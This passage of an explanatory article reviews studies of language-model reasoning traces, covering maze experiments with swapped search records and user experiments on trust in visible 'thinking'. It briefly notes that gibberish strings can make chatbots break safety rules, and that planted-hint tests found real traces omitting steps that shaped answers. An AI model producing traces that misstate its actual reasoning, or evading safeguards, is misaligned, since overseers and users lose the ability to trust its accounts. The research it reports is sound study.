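2. A checking program replayed the model's record. It rejected the whole record if any step was impossible, such as entering a wall, or if the record led to a different path from the one the model gave.
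3. The team trained another model on the same mazes and paths but swapped the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through an unrelated maze.
4. For comparison, they trained a model on mazes and paths with no records at all.

The table gives the results on new mazes of the same kind as those in training. Some models trained on mazes without loops, and others on grids with randomly placed walls.

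| Training mazes | Search records | Correct paths | Valid records among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

On mazes without loops, having a record made an enormous difference, but it hardly mattered whether the record belonged to that maze. On mazes with random walls, records swapped in from other mazes worked much better than matching ones. When tested on cave-like mazes, a kind not used in training, the random-wall model with swapped records found 95% of the paths, compared with 62% for the one with matching records. Evidently, a trace can be very useful to a model even when it does nothing to justify the answer.

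Valmeekam and colleagues also stress that models trained on matching records sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid record. This is weaker evidence, because for mazes without loops, correct paths and valid records went together 97.7% of the time, even though a single error makes a very long record invalid. The link was weaker on harder problems. In a separate run, the team trained a model on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Within that range, 88% of its correct paths had valid records, but for problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 52% did. Longer records leave more room for error, but at a constant error rate the figure would have fallen only to a little under 80%.

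The swapped records also don't show that a model trained on good records ignores them. When the team swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell, then recovered as the swapped share grew towards 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. But the dip could also occur because a model trained on mostly matching records learns to rely on them and is misled by the bad ones, while a model trained only on irrelevant records learns to ignore their content. If so, the content does matter for models that learn from good examples.

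The experiment closest to commercial practice used reinforcement learning that rewarded models only for correct paths. In the model trained on random-wall mazes with matching records, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with valid records fell from 81% to 43%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%. Rewarding only answers can evidently make valid traces less common, though it doesn't always do so.

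These models had 380 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. The team got broadly similar results when it fine-tuned a pretrained model with eight billion parameters. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that models did better on ordinary question answering after training on incorrect steps with correct answers than after training on correct steps. All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that such findings may not carry over to the newest commercial models.

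### Why irrelevant text might help

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes success more likely:

P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

On this account, A doesn't have to make sense to a person. They point out that strings of gibberish can get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. Kambhampati compared the process in Quanta Magazine to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. His working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

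Bubeck's claim that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would is better supported for long problems than for short ones. A language model can perform only a limited number of successive operations for each token. When a calculation needs more than that, with each step depending on the last, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, which it couldn't do with a row of identical dots. The trace must then contain information that the model uses, though a person might not read it correctly. The unit distance proof doesn't show whether a person would read its trace correctly, since mathematicians can check a proof without its trace and the raw trace is not public.

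### Taking steps out

A more direct test is to remove or alter a step and see whether the answer changes. In a 2025 study that Quanta Magazine describes, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in traces from leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to benchmark maths questions. Removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. This supports Mitchell's remark that much of the text can be removed.

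It also leaves 40% to 70% of the steps with more than a minimal effect, and some of the others may matter in ways that the test misses. If a trace works out the same figure twice, deleting either calculation changes nothing, but deleting both might. Checking a correct sum doesn't change the answer either, but the same check would have changed it if the sum had been wrong. In "Thought Anchors" (2025), Bogdan and colleagues try to identify the steps that do matter. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism because it concerns how the text helps the model, not what a user can learn from it. A user has no such test, and a step that determined the answer may look just like one that had no effect.

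### Length as a measure of effort

Users may also take a long trace as a sign of hard work. Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether it is one by comparing the length of their models' traces with the length of the A\* search for the same maze. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation was 0.98 on similar mazes, where 1 would mean the mazes ranked in the same order by both lengths, but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. They also gave the model 100 grids with nothing between start and goal. It solved five, and often generated text until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens.

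But this model couldn't solve any of the random-wall mazes, so the 0.02 describes only failed attempts. It shows that length is uninformative when a model can't solve the problems, but length could still be a good guide when the model is succeeding. The Apple experiments also show that failure can shorten a trace as well as lengthen it.

R1's traces grew longer during training, and DeepSeek's researchers presented this as evidence that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the growth to the training method, which divides the reward for an answer equally among the tokens. By their analysis, this favours longer text.

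Researchers also dispute the comparison with people. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that thinking takes similar effort in reasoning models and humans, using trace length as the measure for models. In 2026 Hu questioned whether trace length reflects cognitive effort or "performative scaffolding", and Vankov and colleagues objected that a correlation between trace length and the time people take can't establish that people and models reason alike. Their objection seems right. Multiplying longer numbers takes people more time and also takes more text to write out, so even a model that only imitated worked examples would show the correlation. Still, an unusually long trace on a familiar kind of problem is a reasonable hint that the problem is hard, but on an unfamiliar kind it may mean only that the model hasn't found a way to solve it.

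## What studies of readers show about trust in visible traces

Critics of the word "thinking" predict that describing software in human terms makes people trust it too much, and that a trace that sounds like a person working through a problem makes people accept wrong answers. Experiments have found little support for the first prediction and mixed results on the second.

### Human-sounding descriptions

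Bender helped run an early experiment on wording. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people short descriptions of eight pairs of invented products, such as a stock-picking app and a restaurant recommender. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in human terms and the other in plain terms. The restaurant app, for example, either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations". Participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, or the one they thought would give its users better output. Some answered both questions.

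On both questions, people chose the product with the human-sounding description 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. With nearly 5,000 choices on each question, a large average effect would have shown up. But the study could have missed a modest one, because the products differed as well as the wording. In the first of two rounds, about 80% preferred one shopping app to its rival regardless of which had the human-sounding description, so the wording had little chance to affect the choice.

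The descriptions most like "thinking" used words for cognition, such as "knows" and "remembers". In the first round, these descriptions were of recommenders and personal assistants, and people favoured them about 56% of the time. In the second round, the team used such words for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared. Recommenders and assistants were now described as agents rather than thinkers, and people still preferred the human-sounding descriptions of them, at least when choosing for themselves. The type of product seems to matter more than the type of word.

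Plain wording can mislead too. One participant read about an email app that ran on "automatic pattern matching", the team's replacement for "artificial intelligence". The participant wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was AI.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested longer texts on 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either humanlike or plain terms. The humanlike text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. The wording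 made little or no difference to their opinions. The survey could detect a change in opinion, because a separate group that read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI did change their views.

The results weaken Bender's practical case for changing words like "thinking", but not her argument about what they mean. But neither experiment asked people to accept or reject an answer, or tested the effect of seeing the word "thinking" every day for years.

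### A visible "thinking" stage

No published experiment appears to have changed only the word "thinking" above a trace. The closest is *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), in which 234 people described personal problems to a chatbot and received a suggestion. Before the reply, two of the three groups saw a panel displaying the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds. The text in the panel stated the chatbot's aim, which was either to be empathetic or to give expert, evidence-based guidance.

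People who saw the panel promising expertise rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, against 61.7 from people who saw no panel. Those who saw the promise of empathy rated it 65.4, which was not reliably different from the score without a panel. Every group's suggestions were generated from the same instructions, so the higher score probably didn't come from better advice. But the panel introduced a label, a promise and a wait all at once, and only one of the four questions behind the score asked about trust, while the other three asked whether the chatbot had understood the user. The experiment also didn't include deliberately bad advice, so it can't show that any of the extra trust was misplaced.

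Waiting for an answer may in itself make the answer look more thoughtful, but it seems to have little effect on trust. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), Tan and colleagues varied the time before an answer began to appear. People who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), one person who waited 20 seconds wondered whether their internet had cut out, but trust ratings stayed high at every delay.

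### Traces beside right and wrong answers

To find out whether traces cause misplaced trust, researchers have to show people some wrong answers. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basic science but usually couldn't solve problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight of these problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

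The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, arguments for and against the answer, or a post-hoc explanation defending it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanation afterward, separately from the process that produced the answer.

The table uses two measures of error. The misjudgment rate is the share of wrong answers that readers accept as correct. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

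| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (misjudgment rate) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. They also say that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for raw traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for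 and against, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. Summaries also slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The conclusion fits post-hoc explanations better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw only the answer, although the paper also says that traces increased it compared with showing the answer alone. Half the answers were wrong, so accepting answers at random would give a false trust of 50%, and people who saw only the answer were close to guessing. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, they would accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so 54 of the 114 accepted answers, or 47%, would be wrong. With a trace, they would accept 75 right answers and the same 54 wrong ones, so false trust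 would fall to 42% even though they caught no more mistakes. The misjudgment rate is the better measure of whether a trace helps people notice errors.

The sample is too small to settle much of this, since each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments. Even if the judgments were independent, the 15-point rise in accepted right answers would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the tiny change in the misjudgment rate would have a margin of about 14. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments. Traces probably did make people accept more right answers, but they could also have raised or lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten points. The improvement from 54.2% to 46.9% when people saw both sides could easily be chance.

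Earlier research gives some support to the pessimistic reading. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The experiment used general knowledge questions and did not test the traces of reasoning models.

Prior knowledge may also matter. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one. Those who said they already knew the answer did worse with a trace, judging 63.6% correctly compared with 80.0% without one. These groups are even smaller, but a long trace could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct judgment.

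### When readers find the trace helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They found the raw trace helpful 56.5% of the time. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find the trace helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

Readers who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Readers who didn't find it helpful accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. This is the study's best evidence for the critics' second prediction, but it doesn't show that a helpful-looking trace caused the mistakes. Readers rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

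The helpfulness ratings are also a poor guide to where an answer came from. Participants gave the post-hoc explanations the highest rating, 83%, above the trace itself. A different model wrote these explanations, so they couldn't show how R1 had reached its answer, and Kambhampati's doubts about reading traces as explanations apply even more strongly to them.

One reason may be that raw traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 25 people rate each of four kinds of text produced for the same five questions about how events in a person's life overlapped in time. On a five-point scale for whether readers understood the reasoning, R1's traces scored 3.46, post-hoc explanations 4.27, summaries of R1's traces 4.55, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts 4.56. R1's traces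 also scored 4.65 for mental demand, against 2.87 for the summaries. The team tested for statistical significance only between R1's traces and the program's, but the gap between R1's traces and their summaries is about as large.

The same paper found that R1's traces were the best training material for three of the four smaller models tested, even though people found them the hardest to follow. The ratings measure whether readers felt they understood the traces, not whether they would notice a mistake. In a companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the instructions described the trace to participants as a step-by-step explanation of how the model arrived at its answer. Kambhampati's group disputes that description, and it may have encouraged participants to read the trace that way.

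Designers can make traces easier to read. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned R1's traces into interactive diagrams with summaries of each stage. In a test with 18 people, the diagrams helped them describe the model's approach more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did. But the diagrams present the trace as written, and Felder and colleagues don't claim that it matches what happened inside the model. If people accept more wrong answers when a trace seems helpful, a clearer display could lead them to accept even more unless it also helps them find errors.

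### Flaws that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice bad reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one picture and a short scenario, with a model's verdict on whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable and a chain of reasoning for it. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had altered the others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

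Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the apparent successes were probably false alarms. A missing step is hard to spot because there is nothing on the page to object to. Anthropic found similar omissions in real traces in its planted-hint tests. Some participants may not have considered a missing step an error, since people often leave obvious steps out of ordinary arguments.

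Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust in the system (0.82). Park and colleagues take this to mean that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. That may be true, but the study didn't assign people to agree or disagree, and people naturally trust a system that shares their moral views. Flaws did reduce trust when people noticed them. Average trust in flawed chains was 1.99 among those who reported an error and 3.12 among those who didn't, close to the 3.23 for sound chains.

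The effect of tone was clearer, because the researchers assigned it at random. They rewrote the chains with confident phrases such as "without doubt", or with hedges such as "might". People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones, while trust hardly changed. So a confident trace can make readers less likely to notice errors, though it may not make them trust the system more. This finding is more directly relevant to Bender's concern about style than the product descriptions are, although the chains were explanations written for the experiment, not raw traces from a reasoning model.

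### Summaries and everyday use

Most users of commercial models see a summary of the trace, but only one of the five groups in the exam experiment was shown one. GPT-4o-mini generated those summaries, so they may differ from the ones OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display. Overall, the summaries in the experiment did no visible harm. But among participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time, those with a summary judged 51.8% of answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for those with the raw trace. A summary may remove false starts that would make a reader suspicious, though with so few people this is only a guess.

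Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting but provide less information about trust. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify what users did after 489,283 chatbot replies in two public collections. They compared users who asked for evidence or confirmation with users who disputed the answer. When a reply included reasoning text, users in one collection leaned towards disputing the answer, while users in the other leaned towards asking for evidence or confirmation. The collections covered different products and users, which could explain the difference. The records don't show whether the answers were right, or whether users who moved on had checked them elsewhere.

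Current models get far fewer exam problems wrong than the 50% in the experiment. If one answer in ten had been wrong and participants had behaved the same way, false trust would have been about 7% with a raw trace and 9% with the answer alone, but participants would still have accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who rarely see a mistake may also stop looking for one. The experiment couldn't detect this because it paid participants to judge eight answers, half of them wrong.
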